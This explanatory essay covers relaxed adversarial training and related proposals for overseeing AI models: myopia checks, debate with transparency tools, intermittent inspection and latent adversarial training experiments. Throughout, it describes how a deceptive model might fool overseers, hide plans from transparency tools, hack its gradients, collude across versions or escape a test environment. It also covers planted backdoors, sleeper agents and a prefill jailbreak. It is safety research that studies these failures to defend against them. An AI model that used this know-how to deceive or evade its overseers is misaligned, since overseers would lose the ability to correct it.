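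A deceptive model that couldn't tell training from deployment would have to misbehave at random. Hubinger calculates the best strategy for a model that gains only by misbehaving at some point in deployment. Suppose that it behaves well with probability q at each step and that any misbehavior in training is detected. Its chance of getting through training and then misbehaving in deployment is qⁿ(1 − qᵐ), which is greatest when qᵐ = n/(m+n). If it gets through training, it misbehaves in deployment with probability m/(m+n), almost exactly the same probability as for accidental failures. With the numbers above, training would also catch it about 63% of the time. So deception adds little to the overall probability of failure if the model can't tell training from deployment, although it could still choose to misbehave when that would do the most harm.

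### Failures that are hard to anticipate

A commenter objected that the adversary has to think of dangerous situations in advance, while the model only has to recognize one when it occurs, which is usually easier. But a model that plans to misbehave on a certain signal must have thought of that signal first, so an adversary with good transparency tools may be able to find it in the model's computation.

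This doesn't work if the model has no plan yet. A model might be honest today only because it hasn't thought long enough or lacks some information about its situation. With more time or that information, it would conclude that deception would benefit it. Hubinger calls this suboptimality alignment. An overseer would have to check both what the model is doing now and what it would decide after learning more. Other AI systems could look for exactly the information that would lead the model to deceive, which makes this failure harder to avoid.

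A model might also learn while it runs. The procedures it learns could then be bad even if its objective is correct. A deceptive model could even choose a way of learning that tends to produce systems with its own goals, and an overseer that checked only the model's direct actions would miss this.

A model trained under this penalty may learn its own version of the overseer's standard. It might use this version to avoid unacceptable behavior or to work out what it can do without the overseer noticing, and the two uses can look the same from outside. Hubinger suggests giving the overseer the model's training history, so that it can see how the model's version developed and whether that version developed to help the model deceive.

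### An overseer made from the model it judges

The adversary, the checker and the probability estimates all come from Amp(M), which relies on help from M. If M is behaving unacceptably, Amp(M) might do the same, which Hubinger calls the recursion problem. For example, a deceptive M could give the person in Amp(M) misleading reports about its own computation.

People can probably make Amp(M) safer than M by remaining part of it, at least early in training. As the overseer, Amp(M) also only needs to stay reliable for the models that training actually produces, even though many other possible models would defeat it.

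Hubinger therefore suggests building the overseer from an older version of the model that people already trust. Suppose people trust the version from step 5,000, and a new version would need at least 1,000 more training steps before it could deceive an overseer built from that one. At step 5,999, the overseer inspects the newest model. If it finds a problem, it inspects a version about halfway between the two and keeps halving the interval until it finds where the problem began, which takes about ten inspections. Developers then return to the version just before that point and change the training so that the problem doesn't recur. If the newest model passes, it can become the next trusted version.

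The number r concerns deception of the overseer, so the procedure could still work even if a model became unacceptable much sooner. Nobody knows how to measure r, but better transparency tools should increase it and give developers more room for error. The halving search also requires a problem to persist once it appears. Otherwise, the overseer could inspect a good version in the middle and then search the wrong half.

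### Four conditions for oversight

A trustworthy Amp(M) must still be able to turn an unacceptable M into an acceptable one. Hubinger calls this the oversight problem and breaks it into four conditions. All four use a small threshold ε, the highest probability of unacceptable behaviour that people will tolerate.

If Amp(M) estimates that the probability is below ε, it must actually be below ε. For this, Amp(M) needs a clear idea of what is unacceptable and a fairly good picture of deployment. The second requirement is awkward because M may have to learn how deployment differs from training, and that information would help a deceptive model. Amp(M) must also judge kinds of situations it has never seen, such as an input containing the factors of RSA-2048. Hubinger thinks this may be manageable, because a condition that M doesn't know about and can't test for won't affect what M does, so Amp(M)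 can ignore it. Amp(M) should know about the other conditions if it knows everything M knows, a property Christiano called ascription universality.

An unacceptable model must also have some pseudo-input that reveals the danger to Amp(M). Hubinger expects this to be easier, because Amp(M) doesn't have to be convinced the model is bad. It starts out uncertain and should stay that way until it understands the model well enough to know it would notice a problem. A bad model therefore has to deceive the tools thoroughly enough to make Amp(M) confident in it, and being hard to read isn't enough to do that.

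The adversary must be able to find that pseudo-input without too much difficulty. In Christiano's original scheme, building a good adversary was the most basic obstacle. Hubinger's version moves much of this work to Amp(M)'s probability estimates, but Amp(M) must still discover any important information that the pseudo-input leaves out. The adversary should be able to see how a transparent model would fail, but if the model is opaque, the adversary can propose any failure that the readable parts don't rule out.

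Lastly, training must be able to find a good model that Amp(M) can confidently recognize as good. The overseer's initial uncertainty helped with the two previous conditions, but it makes this one harder to meet. Suppose ε is one in a thousand. The adversary describes an unusual situation that will occur in 10% of cases, and Amp(M), unable to read the model, estimates a 5% chance that the model would misbehave in it. The penalty is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, five times the limit. If Amp(M) couldn't read either model, it would give a deceptive model and a perfectly safe one the same penalty. For the safe model to pass, Amp(M) has to find positive evidence in the model's computation that it would behave well.

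This is why Hubinger considers transparency the core problem. A good model would presumably try to make itself easy to read, but it might not succeed. Developers also can't just choose a very simple model, because it has to perform about as well as one trained without these restrictions. If a model that is both easy to read and capable enough exists, and training can find it, he thinks the rest of the proposal mostly works, with a few caveats. If no such model exists, he gives the approach little chance.

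Two of his suggestions would reduce how much the overseer has to verify. Developers could train several models and act only on outputs that all of them accept, in which case one good model is enough. If each of three models has an independent 50% chance of being good, the chance that at least one is good is 87.5%. But models trained in similar ways will probably fail in similar ways. Alternatively, if M is readable, the overseer could find out what it believes about how training and deployment differ. Developers could use M only where it can't tell that it has been deployed, or train it to forget the differences. They could then rely on the calculation for independent steps, including the example's 1% failure rate.

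### Three ways to make a model readable

Hubinger distinguishes three kinds of transparency and expects a working method to need some combination of them. With inspection transparency, researchers apply tools to a finished model, for example by fitting a probe or tracing a circuit. With training transparency, they reward the model during training for being easy to inspect, though the model may learn only to look readable. With architectural transparency, they design the network so that its parts have known roles.

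The overseer would use transparency tools to find out what M knows, including knowledge that affects its answers without appearing in them, and which considerations most influence its decisions. It would also want to know what M would do in situations that nobody can produce, such as the RSA case. If M searches among possible plans, the overseer needs to know how M chooses between them.

Hubinger sketches a scheme that would use all three kinds and assumes that the most capable models will be coherent optimizers. Such a model would have a world model (its representation of the world), a search procedure that generates and compares plans, and an objective by which it ranks them. Developers would design the network with a separate component for each. They would inspect it to confirm that each function stayed in its own component, so that no second objective was hidden in the world model, and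 would train the model to keep the functions separate by rewarding it for doing so. Amp(M) could then read the objective directly and would only have to check that the other two components were neutral, meaning that they would serve any objective about equally well.

He also considers the possibility that capable models may not need to be optimizers. Developers could then train a system only to make predictions, and inspect it to confirm that it contained no search procedure. A person would study what the system had learned and make the decisions herself, although this might be too slow to compete with a system that acts on its own.

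In a comment on the post, Rohin Shah objected to the division into world model, search and objective. He guessed that there are many ways to think intelligently that don't separate easily into these parts. He thought such a system could be worth studying for the sake of understanding, but he worried about treating it as a plan. Hubinger replied that the division was a minor part of the post. Shah agreed, though he said it made up much of the section on transparency. He withdrew his opinion from the newsletter he was preparing because he couldn't say clearly what bothered him.

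The objection still applies to the scheme for reading objectives. If a model consists of thousands of overlapping habits, there may be no objective for an overseer to find, and a network designed to have one might perform worse. But the definition of the penalty doesn't require the model to have a separate objective. Amp(M) has to estimate how likely M is to behave unacceptably in a described situation, and it could do this by tracing which features of the situation affect M's actions. The RSA example needs only a comparison and a harmful response, which even a model without any general objective could contain. If Shah is right, the overseer can't check one objective and infer how the model will behave everywhere. It would have to understand many separate mechanisms, which may take far more work.

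The scheme for pure prediction has a similar problem. Another commenter imagined a model that predicts how Apple's share price will change on the day a new iPhone comes out. To predict this accurately, the model might have to work out whether Apple's engineers could solve a technical problem, and so search for a solution itself. An inspection that rejected all search would then reject the best predictors. The inspection would have to allow search that only helps the model predict what engineers will do, and reject search that the model uses to choose its own actions.

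Partly for such reasons, Hubinger came to prefer a version without pseudo-inputs, in which the overseer checks the model directly for a simpler property. His main candidate is myopia. A myopic model chooses each output by a fixed standard for the present step, such as how close the output is to HCH's answer, and ignores what the output will lead to later. Such a model would have no reason to attempt deceptive alignment, whose benefits come only later. The overseer would not have to decide whether the model's goals were good or imagine situations where they might cause harm. But the overseer would still have to look inside the model to see how it chooses its outputs, because a deceptive model in training would give the same answers as a myopic one.

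## How do the combined proposals of 2020 differ?

Relaxed adversarial training is one of several ways to give an overseer both AI help and transparency tools. The designs in Hubinger's 2020 overview differ mainly in when inspection happens and who does it. In one, a person with AI help inspects the model at intervals. Several others train the model on the results of inspection. Debaters can also inspect each other, and in one design the overseer uses one model to inspect a second model, which developers later throw away. Hubinger warns that these are his own versions of the proposals and that their inventors might not endorse them.

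### Four criteria

Hubinger compares the designs on outer alignment, inner alignment and two kinds of competitiveness. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could train a system this way without losing the lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system could do the work people want from advanced AI. He includes competitiveness because a developer who builds nothing causes no catastrophe but doesn't stop anyone else from causing one. A safe system reduces the overall danger only if it is also useful, for example in later alignment research.

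Hubinger judges outer alignment by what a model would do if it achieved the best possible score. In a comment on the blog version of his overview, a reviewer for the Alignment Newsletter thought this standard could mislead, because with almost any training objective, the best possible score might come from tampering with whatever computes it. So we may learn little from the best-scoring model about the models that training actually produces.

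The table compares seven designs. M is the model in training, and Amp(M) is a person answering with M's help. In every design with relaxed adversarial training, M also learns to lower Amp(M)'s estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

| Design | What M learns to do | Who inspects, and when | What the inspector looks for | Particular weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitative amplification with intermittent oversight | Imitate Amp(M) | A person helped by an earlier M, at intervals | Deception, other catastrophic behaviour, or a lack of myopia | M may become deceptive between inspections |
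| Imitative amplification with relaxed adversarial training | Imitate Amp(M) | Amp(M), throughout training | The same | M may learn only to look safe |
| Approval-based amplification with relaxed adversarial training | Win Amp(M)'s approval | Amp(M), throughout training | The same | Approval may reward hiding things |
| Recursive reward modeling with relaxed adversarial training | Earn a reward learned from Amp(M)'s feedback | Amp(M), throughout training | The same, in both M and the reward model | Long-term rewards rule out the simplest myopia check |
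| Amplification with an auxiliary reward and relaxed adversarial training | Imitate Amp(M) and help it succeed at a task | Amp(M), throughout training | The same | M may learn to manipulate the person |
| Debate with transparency tools | Win debates against a copy of itself | The opposing debater, during the debate | Evidence of dangerous reasoning to show the judge | Debaters need examples of deception to learn to find it |
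| Amplification alongside reinforcement learning, with relaxed adversarial training | Imitate Amp(M) and help it predict a separate agent | Amp(M), throughout training | Danger in both M and the agent | The agent may do harm before developers discard it |

### A second chance before release

Developers could simply inspect a finished model before releasing it. Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI in 2019, compared this to a mulligan, a free second shot in golf. Developers who find that a model has learned a dangerous goal can discard it and try again, as Hubinger explains in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019). In a comment on the post, Olah called it "a pretty accurate description" of his views.

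Olah's team practised with an auditing game. One researcher alters a network, for example so that it classifies any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another researcher studies the network's internals to work out what changed, without seeing any of its mistakes. The aim is to find problems reliably instead of by luck.

A mulligan could work well for a model like the CoinRun agent, which had the wrong goal but wasn't hiding it. Hubinger thinks it would probably fail against a deceptive model, because it could be very hard to build tools that work when a model is trying to fool them. He concludes that inspection probably has to happen during training, to keep deception from ever developing.

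The person using the tools may also need help. Olah expected models to become easier to interpret as they approached human ability, because more capable models seemed to have clearer concepts. Beyond that point, he thought their concepts would become increasingly alien. Daniel Filan, reviewing the post about a year later, found the evidence for this weak. Olah's team had since explained parts of some networks by examining individual neurons and weights by hand, a method Filan didn't expect to work at a much larger scale. Hubinger, like Christiano, hopes that an amplified overseer could keep up with the models.

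A commenter on Hubinger's overview put more trust in a design in which an unaided person inspects a model trained for one narrow task than in most of the designs that use amplification. The commenter worried that repeated amplification would produce whatever scores best under the selection process, and that this would eventually be something bad.

### Inspection at intervals

In imitative amplification, M learns to copy the answers of a person who uses an earlier version of M as her assistant. Developers keep this assistant the same for a while so that M has a fixed target, then replace it with a newer version. Intermittent oversight adds an inspection whenever the target changes. The person and her existing assistant examine the new version with transparency tools and search for inputs that make it fail. If they find a problem, developers can fix it or abandon the approach before training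 continues.

This schedule guarantees that the overseer is at least as capable as any target M has imitated. But M may be more capable than its targets, because it might find a much shorter way to produce the same answers and then be able to do things the target couldn't. Developers need M to find such shortcuts, because the method would otherwise take too much computation. Even if the overseer is more capable than M, hiding a plan in a network could be easier than finding it. Hubinger expects the relative difficulty to depend heavily on the available tools.

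Developers don't train M on the findings, so it gets no direct training in how to pass inspections. The main danger is that M becomes deceptive after one inspection and has time to disguise its reasoning before the next. This would be worse if M could also influence how training changes it, which is known as gradient hacking.

### Inspection as part of training

With relaxed adversarial training, the overseer's judgments push M away from deception throughout training, so M has less opportunity to become deceptive unnoticed. However, M might learn to pass the overseer's check without having the property the check is meant to detect. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals* (2020), Hubinger said that the imitative version was the design he worked on most and was probably most optimistic about.

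Approval-based amplification replaces imitation with ratings. Suppose M has to name the largest risk in a hundred-page design. Under imitation, its score depends on how closely its answer matches Amp(M)'s. Under approval, the person rates M's answer with M's help. M can earn a high rating for a risk that nobody else had thought of, or for one that only sounds serious.

This makes M's incentives during inspection worse. M helps the person inspect, but it is also rewarded for her approval, so it may learn to hide facts from her, and to obscure its own computation if the rating depends on what she finds there. But training on approval could also teach M to give more useful information than imitation would, which would make Amp(M) a better overseer. Hubinger doesn't claim to know which effect would be larger.

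The outcome of approval-based training is also harder to predict. Perfect imitation leads to HCH, in which only people do the thinking. With approval, the corresponding tree has a model between each person and the next, and each model is trained to win the approval of a person who relies on an earlier model. Developers could get back to HCH by having the person rate how close M's answer is to the one she would have given before seeing it. But M would then receive no extra reward for an idea she wouldn't have had.

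Recursive reward modeling departs further from imitation. Amp(M)'s feedback trains a reward model, and M learns to earn as much of that reward as possible. The overseer inspects both models. This kind of training is useful for a task such as writing a novel, where a slow chapter may be worthwhile because it improves the ending. But a model that plans for the ending isn't judging each output by the present step alone, so the overseer can't require myopia at every step. It could require M to optimize only for the present episode, such as the writing of one novel, but Hubinger thinks this would be harder to verify.

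If M's objective extends beyond a single episode, its copies might pursue different goals for the final answer and compete for control of it. Reward modeling could still make oversight more effective if it is better than imitation at teaching M to use transparency tools.

Amplification with an auxiliary reward keeps imitation but also rewards M when its answers help the person succeed at some task, such as a debate. To earn this reward, M has to present its knowledge in a form she can use, which may make M easier to understand. But M also learns that its answers can change what she does, and it could use this to manipulate her. If the reward depends on long-term results, it also pushes M away from myopia. Developers could gradually reduce the weight of this reward until only imitation remains, so that training still leads towards HCH. Alternatively, they could keep the reward but limit how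 far M may depart from imitation.

### Inspection by an opponent

In the version of debate that Hubinger considers, M argues against a copy of itself in front of a human judge. Each debater can question earlier versions of its opponent from the same debate, and the judge sees the answers. An earlier version can't adapt its answers to later arguments. The debaters can also inspect these versions with transparency tools. A debater can win by showing the judge that its opponent's computation contains a plan to deceive people. The judge therefore gets help with the inspection as well as with the question.

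It is hard to say what should count as a problem when inspecting a debater. Suppose the first debater recommends Alaska for a holiday and the second has to argue for Bali, although its own computation also favours Alaska. An inspection will show that the second debater is arguing for something it doesn't believe, but that is its assigned role. A ban on all deception would therefore make the debate impossible. A better rule might allow a debater to do anything to win the present debate, as long as it has no aims beyond that debate. This is the same per-episode myopia that recursive reward modeling would need.

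The debaters must also learn how to inspect a network, what to look for, and that finding it helps them win. They need examples of deception to learn to recognize it, which may require developers to create the deceptive models they want to avoid. Hubinger suggested in the Future of Life Institute interview that developers could use non-myopic models as examples instead. But if debaters lose whenever an opponent exposes them as non-myopic, training may teach them to hide that they are non-myopic.

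### Inspection of a second model

Amplification alongside reinforcement learning separates the model that learns to act from the one that developers deploy. An agent, which Hubinger calls π, learns to earn reward in some environment. M, which learns to answer questions, imitates Amp(M) as before, but it also learns to give the person the information she needs to predict what π will do and how the environment will respond. The overseer inspects both models. After training, developers discard π and deploy only M.

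Suppose π learns to defend a computer network and closes a connection that looks harmless. M is rewarded if its explanation lets the person predict both this action and what happens next. If this works across many situations, she can eventually use M's help to defend the network about as well as π does, without π. M's task is also still to imitate and predict, so the overseer may still be able to check that M is myopic at every step. But M has to predict an agent that pursues long-term plans, and it could be difficult for M to do this without learning to plan that way itself.

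A capable and deceptive π could be dangerous before it is discarded. It could escape from its test environment and do harm directly. It could also choose its actions to influence what M learns, and M would carry that influence into deployment. The overseer therefore has to predict whether and when π will behave catastrophically. M's training should help, since it consists largely of making π predictable.

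### Why check for myopia?

Hubinger hopes to avoid looking for deception directly, because a deceptive model has a reason to hide its deception. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he proposed finding a larger group of models that contains every deceptive one and is easier to recognize. Suppose training could produce a thousand models, ten of which are deceptive. An overseer that can't identify those ten may still be able to recognize two hundred non-myopic models that include them. Rejecting all two hundred also rules out 190 models that weren't deceptive, but the method can still succeed if at least one of the other eight hundred is capable enough and training can find it.

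Rewarding only short-term results is not enough to produce a myopic model. Suppose an agent earns reward for going through blue doors, and each training episode contains a few of them. Hubinger thinks that if the agent discovers there will be more blue doors in later episodes, it will probably care about those too. It would then have a reason to deceive, so the overseer still has to inspect its internals.

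A myopic model can't be deceptively aligned, but under approval-based amplification it could still mislead the person to get a higher rating for its current answer. The standard the model follows at each step also has to be good, so Hubinger prefers to combine myopia with the imitation of people.

The overseer must also be able to tell myopic models from others. A commenter on the blog version of Hubinger's overview asked whether an algorithm could do this by testing for an exact mathematical property, or whether a person would have to judge from the output of transparency tools. Hubinger answered that "we still really just don't know". He guessed that myopia would be easier to verify than the absence of deception, but thought researchers needed better tools and a better definition to find out.

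Finally, models that pass the check must be good enough to use. Under imitative amplification, myopia may even help, because a non-myopic model might give short, uninformative answers now to make the person who relies on them easier to imitate later. But if a task depends on long-term planning, an overseer that requires myopia at every step may rule out the models that perform best. Checking for myopia over whole episodes would allow such planning, but the model would have to care about the last step of an episode and not at all about the step after it. Hubinger suspects this is a much less natural way for a model to behave.

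### Could the inspection come too late?

One objection is that a deceptive model may already be able to fool the tools by the time anyone inspects it. A tool that makes a large network understandable has to leave things out, and the model could hide its plan in what the tool omits. Hubinger largely accepts this for a fully deceptive model, so instead of relying on a final inspection, he tries to keep training from ever producing one. A model has no reason to deceive until its goals include later results, so an overseer that checks for myopia might notice that change before the model starts hiding anything.

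The myopia check works if the model changes gradually enough, or is inspected often enough, for the overseer to see the change. If a model starts optimizing for future outcomes and learns to hide this between two inspections, the check has no advantage over searching directly for deception. Relaxed adversarial training leaves less time for this to happen, but only if the overseer's judgments stay accurate as the model learns to satisfy them.

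A commenter on Hubinger's overview raised a different problem, a "cascade of deception". Suppose a person uses version 41 of a model to help her inspect version 42, which has just realized that its goals differ from hers and decided to hide this. When she asks version 41 whether version 42 is deceiving her, version 41 may realize the same about its own goals and also decide to hide it, leaving her with two deceptive models.

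Hubinger replied that this is a case of suboptimality alignment, since version 41 would become deceptive once it had thought about it. He agreed that this might be quite difficult to detect in an earlier inspection. He again suggested checking for myopia. A myopic model should never decide that deception is a good strategy, however long it thinks, so the overseer wouldn't have to predict its future reasoning.

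If version 40 is myopic, it has no long-term reason to lie about version 41. If version 41 then passes an accurate check, the person can use it to inspect version 42, and so on. But a single mistaken pass makes this chain unreliable. If a non-myopic version 41 passed, it would become part of the overseer and might help a non-myopic version 42 pass too. The person's own part in the inspection would then protect her only if she could spot a problem that her assistant was trying to hide.

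### Training cost

Imitative amplification requires many answers from people, although M can sometimes answer for them, for example when it is confident. Training uses a fixed measure of the distance between M's answer and the person's, and M may learn less from each example this way than it would from a person's judgment. Still, Hubinger saw some reason for optimism in the Future of Life Institute interview, because GPT-2 and GPT-3 had learned a great deal from the similar task of predicting text.

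Inspection also has a drawback, because a capable model is no use if it is too hard to read to pass. Relaxed adversarial training needs much more of the overseer's time than periodic inspection, but it also trains M to pass, so developers might reach an acceptable model sooner. Hubinger thinks this depends on whether such training makes models more or less transparent. Approval-based training could make them less transparent if M obscures how it wins approval.

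Approval and reward modeling may save effort, since people only have to rate M's work, not produce examples of it. Debate can use self-play, in which a system improves by playing against itself, as the best Go programs did, but a debate also needs a human judge. Developers could train a model to predict the judge's verdicts, but the debaters might then learn to exploit the model's mistakes. Amplification alongside reinforcement learning requires two models instead of one, but it lets π learn with few restrictions, and teaching M what π has learned resembles distillation, an established method of training one model to reproduce what another can do.

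A commenter on Hubinger's overview questioned whether training cost and performance were separate criteria, since if more training always gives a better system, poor performance means only that developers haven't spent enough. Others replied that most methods eventually stop improving, and that developers pay for training once, while poor performance affects every use of the system.

### What the finished system could do

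Imitative amplification can do at most roughly what HCH can. Hubinger thinks this might be enough for general decision-making, unless some problems need a flash of insight that no tree of people can reproduce. He also doubts that imitating people's language would be a competitive way to learn fine motor control. Designs that add a reward to imitation have the same limit if imitation determines what the model finally learns.

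Approval-based amplification could go beyond HCH by finding ideas that people can recognize as good but would never have thought of. It could also fill its answers with convincing but worthless ideas. If those ideas take years to fail, the system will look better than it is until they do. Recursive reward modeling can also produce ideas that no person would think of, and it can learn long-term strategies that a system working for immediate approval would have no reason to pursue.

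Debate has the strongest theoretical result. With cross-examination, perfect debaters could convince a judge limited to polynomial-time computation of the right answer to any problem in NEXP. NEXP includes problems whose solutions may be exponentially long, too long for the judge to read. Approval-based amplification and recursive reward modeling can handle problems in NP, whose solutions a judge can check quickly. Hubinger cautions that the difference may matter very little in practice, because no training process will produce a perfect debater.

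## Has relaxed adversarial training been tried?

Researchers have tested parts of relaxed adversarial training. The closest experiments use latent adversarial training, in which an adversary provokes failures by changing a model's internal activations. These experiments followed a 2022 study of ordinary adversarial training, in which people had to write complete inputs that made a model fail.

### Attacks that people write

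At Christiano's suggestion, Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tried to build a system that would continue a story without ever injuring a character. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the project, which used injuries as a stand-in for catastrophes. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth. A classifier with 304 million parameters then estimated how likely the new sentence was to introduce an injury. If the estimate was above about 0.2%, the system discarded the sentence and tried again. This strict threshold rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, but raters liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones.

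The researchers first trained the classifier on about 166,000 labelled snippets. They then added examples in three rounds and trained a new classifier after each. In the first round, contractors wrote injuries that the classifier failed to recognize. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased these to produce more. In the third, the contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it. The tool used the classifier's gradients to measure each word's influence, so the human adversaries had some AI help and a little information from inside the model.

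Training made the classifier harder to fool. Without the tool, contractors needed an average of 20 minutes to find a failure in the original classifier and 44 minutes in the final one. With the tool, they needed 13 and 26 minutes.

The researchers also had people label 100,033 ordinary snippets, of which 2,447 contained injuries. The original and final classifiers each missed two of these. Two misses in 2,447 are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%, so even this large test couldn't show whether training had made rare failures several times rarer.

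In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler told Filan that the results were a little disappointing. He sees the contractors' attacks as a loose test for a deceptive model that waits for a sign that it has been deployed, and the random sample as a test for one that misbehaves rarely and at random.

That September, posting as dmz (2022), Ziegler wrote in the retrospective *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the team's original announcement had been too positive. After about 40 minutes with the tool, a colleague had written a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly, and the classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury. The classifier had also learned little from the attacks. With an ordinary threshold of 50%, it classified more than 99% of a held-out set of tool-assisted examples as harmless, although most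 of them contained injuries. Ziegler suspected that much of the apparent improvement came from recognizing telltale signs of the contractors' attacks.

The task was also a poor test of the failures that worried Christiano. The classifier often failed because it was too small to understand the text, and his standard allows mistakes of that kind. Ziegler suggested counting only vividly described injuries and training the story-writing model itself, so that a model would need some skill to fail.

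People can also recognize an injury when they read about one, so the study didn't need amplified oversight. Ziegler told Filan that he saw two problems in alignment: giving a model a good training signal, and making sure it never fails catastrophically. Redwood worked on the second. Shah and colleagues likewise pair amplified oversight with "robust training", which widens the range of training inputs, partly through automated adversarial training.

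Contractors would also struggle to find failures like the RSA-2048 one. Filan quotes a similar example, from Redwood's paper, of a model that misbehaves whenever a cryptographic hash of its input (a kind of scrambled code) begins with 80 zeros. An adversary that inspected the model's weights might notice this rule.

### Attacks on the activations

In *Latent Adversarial Training*, Jermyn (2022) proposed a method he described as a form of relaxed adversarial training, in which the adversary can change the model's internal state. The model being trained (the "Agent") processes an ordinary input, and the adversary (the "Surgeon") looks for a change to the Agent's activations that would make its output bad. Developers then train the Agent to behave well despite that change. Jermyn compared the changes to intrusive thoughts, which a person can learn not to act on.

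The mathematical version treats a model as two functions. The early layers, f, turn an input x into activations f(x), and the later layers, g, turn those activations into an output. L measures how far the output is from the desired answer y. Ordinary adversarial training changes the input by some amount δ:

min over the weights of [max over δ of L(g(f(x + δ)), y)], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Latent adversarial training changes the activations instead:

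min over the weights of [max over δ of L(g(f(x) + δ), y)], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

In both cases, the adversary chooses a change δ, of size at most ε, to make the loss as large as possible, and training then adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. To find δ, researchers usually take repeated steps in the direction that increases the loss fastest. If a step goes past the limit, they move δ back to the nearest permitted point.

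Suppose a model has one activation that is 0 on ordinary inputs and rises to 1 when the input contains the factors of RSA-2048. The model misbehaves whenever this activation is above 0.5. If the adversary can shift activations by up to ε = 0.6, it can raise this one to 0.6 on a harmless input and trigger the bad behaviour without factoring anything. Training can then weaken the link between the activation and the behaviour. If ε is only 0.4, the adversary can't reach the threshold this way, so it finds nothing and the model will still misbehave when given the factors.

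An adversary with too much freedom always wins. For example, if developers want a model never to write "kill", an adversary that can change the last layer can force it to write that word. Jermyn therefore suggested keeping the Surgeon away from the last few layers, limiting the size of its changes, and letting it change only perhaps 10% of the activations in a layer. He also wanted the Surgeon to be a simple search program, because a sophisticated one might itself be misaligned.

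A commenter asked whether this training would push models to scramble their internal computation so that an adversary couldn't find anything useful to change. Stephen Casper, who later co-led the first experiment described below, replied that a model could do this only as far as it knew and could control its own activations. His reply mainly addresses deliberate scrambling, but training rewards any arrangement that is hard to attack, whether or not the model intends it.

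### The experiments of 2024

The main experiments date from 2024 and use models with at most 8 billion parameters, so they are early evidence about systems much weaker than today's.

In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) credit Christiano, Hubinger and Jermyn for ideas behind the method. They planted backdoors in models, which make a model respond in a particular way to a trigger. They then trained the models on data without the triggers while changing either the inputs or the activations. For text, the input changes were to the embeddings, the numbers that represent each word or word fragment. For comparison, they also trained a version with random changes to the activations.

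The largest gains were in image classification. The researchers planted eight backdoors in ResNet-50, a standard image model, and tested it against 18 kinds of attack that they hadn't used in training. On a measure that combined ordinary accuracy with resistance to these attacks, latent training improved the model 68% more than input training did. Latent training's advantage was also 68% for removing backdoors triggered by a small patch in the image, but only 1.5% for those triggered by natural features.

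For text classification, Casper and colleagues used Redwood's injury data, including the attacks its contractors had written. Latent training had an advantage of only 1.1% against those attacks and 1.0% in removing backdoors. In the language model Llama-2-7B-chat, it removed backdoors better than training with embedding changes on one dataset and worse on another. In some configurations, all three kinds of training made a backdoor stronger. The results depended heavily on which layer the adversary changed.

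This adversary looked for any change that made the desired answer less likely. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) gave the adversary a specific bad answer to aim for. For example, if someone asks for help with a crime, the adversary changes the model's activations to make it comply, and training teaches the model to refuse anyway.

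They tested this targeted version on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. In one attack on Llama-3-8B, the attacker writes the beginning of a harmful answer and lets the model continue. This attack succeeded 48.8% of the time against the original model, 13.5% after additional training to refuse, and 6.8% when that training included attacks on the embeddings and hidden layers. The score on a general knowledge test was 63.9% after refusal training alone and 61.3% with the attacks added. The Llama 3 experiment didn't include a version with attacks on the embeddings alone, so it doesn't show how much the attacks on the hidden layers contributed.

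The method also took much less compute than searching for harmful text. Activations can change gradually, so gradients can guide a search through them, but text changes in discrete steps, so gradients can't guide that search directly. R2D2, an adversarial training method that searches for text, required over 700 times as many passes through Llama 2 and did better on only one measure. This is some evidence against the view of another commenter on Jermyn's post, who thought finding a useful internal change would be no easier than finding an input.

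The backdoor experiment comes closest to the RSA problem. Sheshadri and colleagues took five language models in which other researchers had planted secret keywords that triggered harmful answers. They trained the models on harmful and harmless text without the keywords, then scored their answers with a reward model trained to distinguish safe answers from unsafe ones. With one of the keywords present, the average score was −12.9 at first, −8.7 after ordinary preference training and 2.7 after the same training with latent attacks. Latent attacks greatly improved the results for all five keywords.

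Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that this solves the problem of "sleeper agents", models that Hubinger and others trained in 2024 to behave harmfully when a prompt indicated that the year was 2024. Adversarial training could strengthen that backdoor. But Sheshadri and colleagues didn't use those models in their experiment, and they already knew roughly what bad behaviour to train against. A developer looking for an unknown form of deception wouldn't know this.

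It is also unclear whether latent training removes a dangerous capability or only suppresses it. In another experiment, researchers trained models to forget hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security, then retrained them repeatedly on only two examples of the material. On average, the retraining restored 74.7% of the lost performance in models trained without latent attacks and 59.9% in models trained with them. Latent training made the knowledge harder to recover, but much of it was probably still there.

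### Work since 2024

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) calculated a "refusal direction" for a latently trained Llama-2-7B-chat from the difference between its activations on harmful and harmless requests. They then removed that direction while the model responded to 520 harmful requests. The model still refused 16.9% of them, compared with 20.4% for the original model and 38.1% for a version trained against changes to its embeddings.

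The difference between 16.9% and 20.4% could be chance, but the gap from 38.1% is too large for that. Latent training had concentrated refusal in two directions, which made it easier to remove. Casper and colleagues never intended the method to protect against someone who can edit activations, so this finding doesn't contradict their results. But it shows that training against one kind of internal change can leave a model vulnerable to another.

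By 2026, researchers were using latent adversarial training as an ordinary safety technique. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses it as a baseline defence. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) replaces the usual harmful examples with 66 statements about personality traits, in the hope that the model will learn to resist harmful requests without being trained on them directly. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) describes a similar method, in which the adversary pushes the model to agree with undesirable statements.

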